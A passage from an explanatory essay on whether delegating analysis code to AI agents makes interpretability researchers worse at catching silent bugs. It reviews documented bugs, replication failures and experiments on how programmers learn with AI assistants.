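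The change can also mislead coding agents. NNsight, a library for reading and editing activations, provides a guide for AI agents. An April 2026 copy of the guide still describes GPT-2's layers as returning tuples, and recommends `output[0][:] = 0` to set all of a layer's activations to zero. According to the page for nnsight version 0.8.4, from November 2026, a GPT-2 layer's output is now a plain tensor. An agent that followed the old guide with a current installation would therefore set only the first text's activations to zero, without getting an error. The guide's next example, `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0`, would raise an error, because it indexes three dimensions and `output[0]` now has only two. Whether the bug is silent can therefore depend on how the agent writes the line.

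### A constructed example

The following case is invented, but it uses GPT-2's real dimensions. A researcher wants a steering vector for cheerfulness. The code runs eight cheerful prompts of twelve tokens each through GPT-2 and takes the average activations of their last tokens at one layer:

```python
h = layer.output[0]         # activations for all 8 prompts
last = h[:, -1]             # last token of each prompt
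vector = last.mean(dim=0)   # average over the prompts
```

(A proper steering vector would also subtract an average for neutral prompts, but the bug works the same way without that step.) The script was correct when the layer returned a tuple. After the update, the same three lines do something else:

| Line | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | 8 × 12 × 768 numbers, for all prompts | 12 × 768 numbers, for the first prompt only |
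| `last` | 8 × 768 numbers, the last token of each prompt | 12 numbers, the last coordinate of each token |
| `vector` | 768 numbers | 1 number |

The second line still takes the last entry along the second dimension, but that dimension now contains coordinates rather than tokens, so the "vector" is the average value of coordinate 768 over the twelve tokens of the first prompt.

The researcher then tests the vector on new prompts, one at a time, by adding it, multiplied by five, to the activations. If the vector is a single number, Python raises no error and adds five times that number to all 768 coordinates of every token.

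GPT-2 cancels such a shift because layer normalisation subtracts the activations' mean and divides by their standard deviation before each part of a layer uses them. Suppose a token has only four coordinates, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4, so subtracting it gives −3, −1, 1 and 3. Adding 2 to every coordinate gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, whose mean is 6, and subtracting that gives the same four numbers. The standard deviation doesn't change either. Each later layer therefore receives the same normalised input and computes the same result. A final normalisation removes the shift before the model predicts the next word, so the predictions are identical except for rounding. The researcher concludes that steering for cheerfulness does nothing at this layer.

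Printing `vector.shape` would reveal the bug, because the output would be empty instead of showing 768. People who have written a lot of this code often print shapes out of habit, and an agent could do it too. A researcher who knows models but has never opened the script could still notice that an effect of exactly zero is suspicious. Multiplying the vector by 100 would make the problem clearer, because a real direction of that size would probably turn the text into gibberish, while the faulty one would still have no effect.

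This clue is easy to miss because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs can produce different texts even if the steering does nothing. If the script generates texts with and without steering and scores how cheerful they are, the averages will differ a little by chance. The agent might then report a small, statistically insignificant effect, which a real but useless vector would also produce. To see that the effect is exactly zero, the researcher would have to compare the model's probabilities for the same prompt with and without steering, or use the same random seed for both runs.

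The clue would be missing on the Qwen and Llama models that Dumas wrote about. Their normalisation divides by the activations' typical size without subtracting the mean, so adding the same number everywhere changes the predictions. The researcher would see some effect, probably unrelated to cheerfulness, and could reasonably attribute it to a poor steering vector. Printing the shape would reveal the bug just as well as on GPT-2.

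### What nnterp's checks cover

According to Dumas, nnterp's automated tests caught the real change on the day the new version came out. Because the tests run automatically, they don't depend on a researcher suspecting a problem. The library also removes the usual cause of the mistake, the need to write `[0]`, because `model.layers_output[5]` gives the activations as a tensor whether the underlying layer returns a tensor or a tuple.

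The tests check nnterp's access to the model, not the researcher's analysis. A researcher who writes `model.layers_output[5][0]` out of habit, or whose agent writes it because it learned from older scripts, gets only the first prompt, as in the constructed example. The test that interventions affect the output would still pass, because it uses nnterp's own intervention. The project's documentation describes an untested kind of model that loads successfully as "probably working correctly". Dumas is suitably cautious elsewhere, calling the tests sanity checks rather than guarantees.

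Dumas had to know what each layer should return, but the tests still protect nnterp users who don't.

### Two formulas for the same quantity

A bug can also arise between two pieces of code that each work as intended. In *stefanhex's shortform*, the researcher stefanhex asked whether sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations well because the activations consist of sparse features, or merely because similar activations form clusters. To test this, stefanhex compared autoencoders for a small model, Pythia-70M, with k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. The autoencoders had about 4,000 or 16,000 features, and k-means used about the same numbers of groups.

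At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance in the activations. Only autoencoders that used more than 100 features at a time matched that. This would have been a problem for anyone who took good reconstruction as evidence for sparse features. After the correction, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than better ones. stefanhex then did not consider the result evidence either way.

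The main error was that the clustering and autoencoder figures came from different definitions of explained variance. Researchers use at least two. One divides the total squared error by the total variance and subtracts the result from one. The other divides error by variance for each activation, averages the ratios, and subtracts the average from one. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 1 and 9 from the mean, and a method reconstructs them with squared errors of 0.5 and 0.9. The total error is 1.4 out of 10, so the first definition gives 86% explained. The separate ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3, so the second gives 70% for the same reconstruction.

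The author had taken "decent care" to check the code for silly mistakes. A reader found the bug after trying to reproduce the result and explaining only 60% of the variance. With stefanhex's formula, the reader's figure rose to 72%, which suggested the formula was a cause. The reader also had a theoretical reason to doubt the result, since clustering amounts to an autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time, and an autoencoder that can use several should do at least as well.

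### The knowledge that exposed each bug

The cases differ in what someone needed to know to find the bug, and this affects how much delegation would threaten its discovery.

| Bug | What gave it away | Knowledge involved |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of key in ROME | A cluster of huge updates | Mathematics of the method |
| Extra bias in ghost grads | A reading of several implementations | Mathematics of the method |
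| Tensor instead of tuple | An automated check | Behaviour of the library |
| Mixed definitions of explained variance | A reader's failed reproduction | How the two methods should compare, and how each formula works |
| All features marked as dead | Not reported | Probably how the training code tracks dead features |

In three of the five cases, finding the bug required understanding the method's mathematics or how its results should compare. Researchers could keep that understanding without writing any code, since it can come from papers and derivations. This weakens the idea that people gain this knowledge mainly by debugging. Much of it is also written down, so a researcher could ask an agent to compare the equation in ROME's paper with the matching line of its source code.

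But the people who found these bugs also worked closely with code. The reader who questioned the clustering result ran a separate analysis, and Gupta and colleagues had made thousands of edits before they suspected the implementation. Recognising the wrong key was easier for them than deciding to look for one, which they did after searching the mathematics without success. We can't tell from the published reports whether someone who had delegated those experiments would also have come to suspect the code.

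People who hadn't written the code found the bugs in ROME, in the copied versions of ghost grads and in the clustering comparison. If that is typical, one researcher's loss of skill is less of a threat than a field in which nobody reads or reruns anyone else's code. Agents make it much easier to rerun an analysis, which should help, but they could repeat the original mistake if they work from the same outdated guide or misprinted formula.

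### Bugs that nobody reports

Case reports include only the bugs that somebody caught, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of bugs are caught. Bugs are more likely to be caught in popular code, such as ROME's, or when a result is surprising enough that a reader checks it. Reporting also depends on how easy it is to admit a mistake. Anthropic reported its ghost grads bug in notes that it asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, and the bug might not have fit in a formal paper.

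Most of the faulty code also predates the widespread use of coding agents. Specialists wrote ROME and Anthropic's autoencoder code, so being able to write analysis code does not prevent silent bugs. These cases do not provide the comparison needed to tell whether agents make such mistakes more often, or whether researchers who delegate are worse at finding them.

Having two experts independently check the same scripts gives an estimate of how many bugs go unnoticed. Suppose the first finds ten bugs and the second finds eight, with four in common. The second expert found four of the first's ten, or 40%. If the second expert also found 40% of all the bugs, there are about 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Together the two found fourteen, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because a silent bug that one expert misses tends to be hard for the other to see.

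## Replication failures in machine learning and interpretability

Having two experts read the same scripts can only reveal mistakes in code. In a replication, someone tries to obtain a published result again, or puts it to a harder test, and looks for the cause if it doesn't hold up. The cause may be a coding error, a design error, or a failure to generalise, meaning the result was correct for the original models or data but doesn't hold for others.

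Writing the code by hand mainly guards against coding errors, though working closely with the data might also help researchers notice a missing control. It can do little about a result that is true of one model but doesn't hold for another, because careful coding on the first model doesn't show how the second behaves.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training, so that the model scores better than it would on new cases. Suppose the researcher with the film reviews uses all 200 to pick the most promising of the 768 columns before setting half the reviews aside to test a probe. Even if the activations had nothing to do with sentiment, about 38 columns would by chance correlate with the labels at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher chose these columns because they fit all 200 reviews, so they also fit the test half, and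 the probe appears to work.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found documented leakage in 17 fields that had adopted machine learning, affecting 294 papers. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* later reported about 650 affected papers, which is probably a vast underestimate, since people who check a field systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample. *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, doubled the number of known cases by using language models to search the literature. Leakage can also go unnoticed for years. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer paper published in Nature in 2020 had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

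Leakage is a coding error if the researcher meant to split the reviews first but the script splits them later, and a design error if the researcher didn't know that the order mattered. The totals combine both kinds. Most of the papers in the 2023 survey must predate coding agents, so writing their own code did not protect these scientists. Reading other people's code did help. The Princeton University team used in-depth code review for its own investigations, according to the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

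### Gains that came from the scoring

Many recent papers report that language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, also improve in other subjects. When a model is scored, a program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in its text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from the extractor.

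In one example, a question about a runner's average speed, the base model (the model before this training) ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model also chose B, but put the letter in a box, a format common in mathematics. An extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 science questions, the measured improvement was 30.6 percentage points with this extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that also reads answers in the running text.

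Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with answer extractors copied from public code. It was 4.0 points with Lyu's own extractor, so 82% of the measured gain came from a change in answer format. When Lyu used language models to read the answers instead, that share was 77%.

The box-only extractors had no bug and worked well on free-form mathematics problems, where both models box nearly all their answers. The design error was using them to compare the models when they wrote their answers in different places. Anyone could have spotted this by reading a few of the base model's supposedly wrong answers.

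These figures don't measure how much of any published gain is false, because Lyu generated new outputs from the released models and was the one who applied the box-first extractors to these tests. For a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and different training, almost none of the gain came from format. But published comparisons may have had similar problems. Lyu cites an essay by Chandak and colleagues, who compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official ones and argued that part of the reported gains came from evaluations that scored the base models too low.

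A baseline can also mislead by chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). On small tests, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the hardware also moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

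If a model's score has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the difference between two models run once each has a standard deviation of about 14 (10 × √2), so a 10-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces this to about 4.5, and running an evaluation too few times is a design error. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated small reasoning models under the same conditions, recent improvements on AIME 2024 fell within the range that the starting model reached when only the random seed changed. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, held up better.

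### Interpretability scores on random networks

Interpretability researchers can do a simple check for design errors by applying their method to a network that has learned nothing. In an early example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, and some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps therefore couldn't have shown much about what the classifier had learned.

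Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For each size of the Pythia language model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on versions with random weights. In a control, they replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred, so that no word had a stable representation.

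The test used 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which words in other texts would activate it. A feature counted as interpretable if these predictions were accurate. The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest model than in the largest.

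A likely reason is that language is already sparse before a network processes it. The word "tasks" appears in few texts, and a random network still gives it recognisable activations, so an autoencoder can find a "tasks" feature that is easy to describe. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score is not enough to prove that autoencoders learn anything from trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders fail to do so.

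In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while holding some of each autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values. The version closest to a normal autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal one, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts with a probe, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

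These close results are less damning than they seem, because the version that did best overall wasn't fully random. Each of its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector of length one can meet that condition with a component of length 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)) at right angles to the start, and training determines where that component points. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. On the probing test, however, the frozen directions matched the normal autoencoder's score of 0.70 in one setting.

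They also ran a known-answer test, which applies an analysis to a case whose correct result is known in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had defined and trained four types of autoencoder to recover those features. With realistic feature frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. A researcher using real activations, whose true features are unknown, could have measured only the explained variance.

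The flaw that both studies exposed, a missing control, is a design error.

### Steering methods on other models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The original studies had each used only a handful. One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make models more truthful. It compares the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours words whose probability has risen between the two.

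The original DoLa study had reported that the method raised one measure of truthfulness on the model Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues discovered that the evaluation had left out a step. DoLa gives each token the score

log(q_L / q_P)

where q_L is the token's probability at the last layer and q_P its probability at the earlier one. A function called softmax should then turn these scores into probabilities. The original evaluation skipped it and added up the raw scores as if they were the logarithms of probabilities. Such a logarithm is never above zero, so extra words can't raise an answer's total, but a raw score can be positive. At an average of 0.5 per token, a four-token answer would get 2 and a ten-token answer 5, just for being longer.

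Restoring the softmax lowered the result from 0.64 to 0.52, so the mistake had produced about half of the reported gain of 0.23. Omitting the softmax was a coding error because the method's formula includes it. The remaining gain was real for Llama 7B, but of the nine other models, only Pythia showed anything similar. Llama 2 7B rose from 0.43 to 0.44, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 fell from 0.63 to 0.46. DoLa assumes that a model settles on facts gradually over its layers. In several of the models, however, right and wrong answers became likely at the same late layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one did little to distinguish them.

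The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A model given five pairs such as "France, Paris" will usually continue the pattern for a new country. The researcher extracts a vector from the model's activations on prompts with examples, inserts it into a run without examples, and checks whether the model still does the task. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. After an extensive search for the best settings, the figure was 52%, and for task vectors it was 35%. These figures are on the high side because they use the best layer for each combination.

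Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, carry the information about the task. On GPT-J, one of the original models, about ten heads were usually enough. On a version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities didn't work until it included 128 heads, which no one could have learned from the GPT-J code.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined whether Anthropic's 2024 findings on sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet held for Llama 3.1 8B. They used publicly available autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

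Other features were less reliable. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When they suppressed it and prompted the model with a funeral scene, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently tracked the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Weakly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at twice the strength. A feature with a label about climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens.

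Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and give no failure rate, so we can't tell whether there are a few failures like the coffin feature or thousands. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. They also used a different model and far smaller autoencoders than Anthropic, whose largest had about 34 million features, so the unreliable steering could be a failure to generalise. The wrong labels look more like a design error, because an automated system wrote them from samples of text that activated each feature, and those samples may not have mentioned coffins.

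It isn't obvious how much a finding about one model should apply to others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that focus on the previous word in four small Pythia models, each trained with nine different random seeds. Such heads appeared in all of them after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network varied more than the timing. Findings can fail to generalise because researchers claim too much for a correct observation. A researcher who found such a head in layer 3 of one model could have claimed that similar models also develop one early in training, which would have replicated well, or that they also have it in layer 3, which might not have.

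### Nearly parallel features

A replication can also turn up something that the original researchers missed, without overturning their result. In 2023 Anthropic reported that most features in its widest autoencoders almost never fired and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work and found that these features had nearly parallel encoder vectors, the weights that determine when a feature fires. An autoencoder trained with a different random seed had the same shared direction, and Nanda couldn't find a meaning for it.

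Anthropic later proposed that the recurring direction was mainly a by-product of how the autoencoder was set up, rather than a discovery about the language model, as its recurrence might suggest. The autoencoder's code subtracted the decoder bias from the activations before passing them to the encoder. Some of the language model's neurons are barely active on any text, so after the subtraction the encoder receives almost the same nonzero number from them every time. If that number is 0.1 for one neuron and a feature gives that neuron a weight of −3, the feature's score falls by 0.3 on every input, which makes the feature fire less.

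According to this account, the rare features never came to represent anything useful, so training kept making them fire less. It reduced their weights on other neurons towards zero and used the quiet neurons to lower their scores further. All the rare features ended up with the same few weights, so they pointed in the same direction. Anthropic called this a potential account and confirmed some of its implications on larger models.

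The code did what its programmers intended, so the artefact came from the design. To find it, Nanda had to train autoencoders and then examine their weights, which isn't necessary for computing the usual scores.

### Would writing the code have helped?

The table sorts the cases by their main cause.

| Case | Main cause | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Coding or design error | Code review and systematic checks |
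| Gains from boxed answers | Design error | A second extractor on the same outputs |
| Gains within the range of chance | Design error | Repeated runs |
| Good autoencoder scores on random networks | Design error | A random control |
| Missing softmax in DoLa | Coding error | Re-evaluation with the correct formula |
| Steering methods that fail on other models | Failure to generalise | Tests on more models |
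| "Coffee" feature that responds to "coffin" | Design error | Hand-picked texts |
| Nearly parallel encoder vectors | Design error | Retraining and a look at the weights |

Only the DoLa case is clearly a coding error. As with the documented bugs, most of the original work predates the widespread use of coding agents, which might suggest that writing code by hand is a weak safeguard.

That conclusion seems fair for design errors, but it doesn't follow for coding errors, because the table omits errors that people caught before publication. Suppose a group of projects begins with 40 coding errors and 20 design errors. The researchers write and debug their own code, and in doing so catch 36 of the coding errors but only 5 of the design errors. That leaves 4 coding errors and 15 design errors in the published work, so almost 80% of the published errors are design errors even though hands-on work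 removed 90% of the coding errors. If the researchers delegated the code and caught only half of the coding errors, they would publish 20 of them instead of 4. We would expect design errors to dominate the table if hands-on coding worked well, but also if coding errors were rare to begin with.

The usual ways of re-examining results are also better at finding design errors than bugs. A replicator who adds a control but uses the original team's library will reproduce any bug in it. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both built on existing open-source code for training or evaluation. This is sensible because it keeps their results comparable with earlier ones, but it makes the researchers unlikely to find mistakes in that code.

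The cases only partly support the inference that hands-on coding must be valuable because re-implementation exposes errors. Nanda's finding and the discovery of the mixed formulas in stefanhex's clustering comparison both came from redoing the work. But Ronge and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders, Hochlehnert and colleagues mainly ran existing models more often, and Lyu's new extractor is a small program. Most of these researchers exposed the problem by making a comparison missing from the original work, and an agent could have written the code for it from a short description.

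Someone would still need to ask an agent for that comparison, and practical work can suggest what to ask for. Korznikov and colleagues tried their partly frozen autoencoder because they had noticed that the training loss levelled off early while the feature directions stayed near their starting points. People notice such things by watching training runs. They can do this without writing the training loop, but those who write it usually look at its output many times before it works. Similarly, someone debugging an answer extractor would read the outputs it failed on and see correct answers written outside the box.

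Much of the protection may therefore come from looking at raw outputs and intermediate numbers, which people have to do when they code by hand but can skip when they delegate. If so, a researcher who delegates the script but reads fifty outputs and plots the weights would keep much of that protection. The missing softmax is harder to catch this way because the scores it produced looked like an impressive improvement. Finding it required comparing the evaluation with the formula.

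None of these studies compares hand-written with delegated code, and papers seldom record which lines an agent wrote. Even with such records, a comparison would need many replications. In the earlier invented example, 9% of a hand-coder's results had an undetected bug, against 15% for a researcher whose agents wrote code with no fewer bugs than a person's. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require re-examining about 460 results of each kind closely enough to find every bug. It would take less work to give people the same task with and without an agent and then test what they understand.

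## Experiments on what programmers learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI use affects programmers learning an unfamiliar library, though the AI was a chat assistant rather than a coding agent. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly professionals and freelancers, who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program works on other tasks while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

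### Learning Trio with and without an assistant

Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ticks while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to work as fast as possible, and their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

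The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on Trio's concepts, on what pieces of code do, and on finding bugs. Nobody could use AI for it. The AI group averaged about 50% and the hand-coders 67%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, described this as scoring "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points. Relative to the hand-coders' score, the AI group did about a quarter worse. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is only 15 percentage points, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

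Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 0.738 (p = 0.010). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen hand-coder would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The estimate is rough because each group had only 26 people, and the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group saved little time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. It took about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the hand-coders, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Although the hand-coders learned more, four of them ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished.

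These results show the effect of having an assistant available, which is a weaker intervention than delegating code to it. Only 16 of the 25 AI users whose screen recordings survived asked the assistant to write any code.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, an experiment's control group may include people who used AI, which would make any loss of learning look smaller.

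### Errors as practice

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, and there were only a few questions of each type, so it is weaker evidence than the total score. But it fits the recordings, in which the median participant who coded by hand ran into three errors and the median AI user ran into one.

Many of the errors were typos, but people could learn how Trio works by fixing some of the others. For example, `trio.sleep(1)` without the keyword `await` doesn't pause the program. It only creates an object that represents the pause, and Python warns that the object was "never awaited". To remove the warning, a programmer has to learn what `await` does, which was one of the quiz topics. Most AI users' code worked the first time they ran it, so they could finish without learning what happens when `await` is missing.

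Shen and Tamkin suggest that the hand-coders became better at debugging because they resolved such errors themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI, and the hand-coders also spent more time actively coding. Persistence may also matter. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had used AI did worse once they had to work without it, and were more likely to give up.

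Practice with errors that Python reports may also help people find silent bugs. Researchers who run into the error caused by the outdated NNsight guide learn that the layer now returns a tensor, and may then suspect the guide's other line, which fails silently. If an agent runs into the error instead, it fixes the line and carries on, and the researcher sees only a script that runs without errors.

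### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
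| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who wrote their own code and asked only conceptual questions did about as well as the hand-coders, and were slightly faster than the AI group's average. The two highest scorers let the AI write the code, which suggests that typing it may not be essential. AI users who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it.

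Participants chose how to work, so these patterns are not evidence that a way of working causes a score. The four who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, which would explain both their low scores and their slow progress. Those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or better prepared. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people, so a third scoring 40% would have lowered it to about 71%.

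Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in a larger study, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, but it had the same problem. They taught 318 university students either Python or game theory and randomly gave two-thirds of them access to GPT-4o. Everyone took the exam without AI. Students who had tried problems before asking GPT-4o, or had checked its answers, tended to score higher, while those who had copied answers did little better than students without access. But students who knew more beforehand were also more likely to try problems first or check answers. In the Python course, differences in how students used AI accounted for about a third of the link between prior knowledge and exam score.

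Yi and colleagues also had a category for students who caught and corrected the AI's mistakes. No students in the Python course fell into it because GPT-4o got nearly all the problems right. Better models may therefore give learners fewer chances to practise finding errors in AI-written code.

### Familiarity with code that an agent wrote

An agent that edits files directly leaves less for the user to do than a chat assistant. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web game. Some worked with an agent. The others used a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI.

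People who used the agent finished faster and met more of the game's requirements than people who used the chatbot, but they knew their own code less well. When shown two equivalent snippets, they picked the one from their own code 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 96% for chatbot users. They identified a snippet's purpose 63% of the time, compared with 86%. The two groups did about equally well, at 74% and 75%, when asked what would happen if a piece of code changed. That question is arguably the closest to debugging, though Balepur and colleagues suspect it was too easy.

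All the students then had to add features to their games using only the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. A statistical model suggests that the agent's users began with better code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out. The students weren't randomly assigned different levels of understanding, so this explanation is less certain than the result itself.

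Users who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming test, so careful review may not fully explain the gap.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether such a gap lasts. They gave 55 first-year students three short C programming exercises to complete with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises, and the web search group scored 69%. But the ChatGPT group did worse on questions about the exercises, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. By then, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the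 web search group.

The students who used ChatGPT remembered less from the start but didn't forget faster. They spent 16 minutes on the exercises, while the search group spent 24, so some of the gap may reflect less time with the material. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for this because saving time is part of what the tool does.

Both experiments mainly measured code familiarity, so they provide less evidence about the general skill of spotting mistakes in unfamiliar code.

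### Results that show no loss, or a gain

Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, tested students as they modified an existing program. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance on the tasks but did not detectably change how well they understood the code (p = 0.59). Students who understood more went back 4.7 times as often as the others to inspect code they had just written.

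*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined ten earlier studies, with 1,069 school and university students, and also found no clear effect of AI on learning to program. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% CI −0.18 to 0.47). The result depended on whether students could use AI in the exam. When they could, those who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. When they couldn't, the difference was −0.06 (95% CI −0.36 to 0.24).

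This makes it unlikely that AI usually reduces learning as much as it did in the Trio experiment. But the effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so AI could greatly reduce learning in one setting even if its average effect is near zero. Only four of the ten studies were experiments. Most of the ten were of courses, where a teacher may guide how students use AI, whereas a professional who has to finish a script has no such guidance.

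Outside programming, some trials found clear learning gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests taken without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports that AI tools that instructors had adapted to their courses raised scores on supervised exams.

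The results may differ from those of the Trio experiment partly because of how people used the time they saved. Contractor and Reyes' AI group spent as long on learning as the others, but shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. More than half asked the AI to explain concepts. Their pay also depended partly on how well they did, whereas the programmers who learned Trio were paid a flat fee and told to hurry. The few students who simply had AI write for them submitted better essays, but lost that advantage a week later when they wrote without AI.

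The subject probably matters too. An explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but people may have to practise finding bugs to learn how. AI's explanations may therefore help interpretability researchers more with understanding models than with debugging.

Evidence from longer periods is mostly observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but looked for likely signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among ordinary users, a one-standard-deviation increase in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and not statistically significant.

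Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Interpretability researchers are also a selected group, but they may have used AI for the work that got them hired. If so, hiring would be less likely to screen out people who never learned to debug.

Yao also summarises a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. If programming is similar, people who already have a skill may learn from AI's work more reliably than beginners.

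### Making people explain the code

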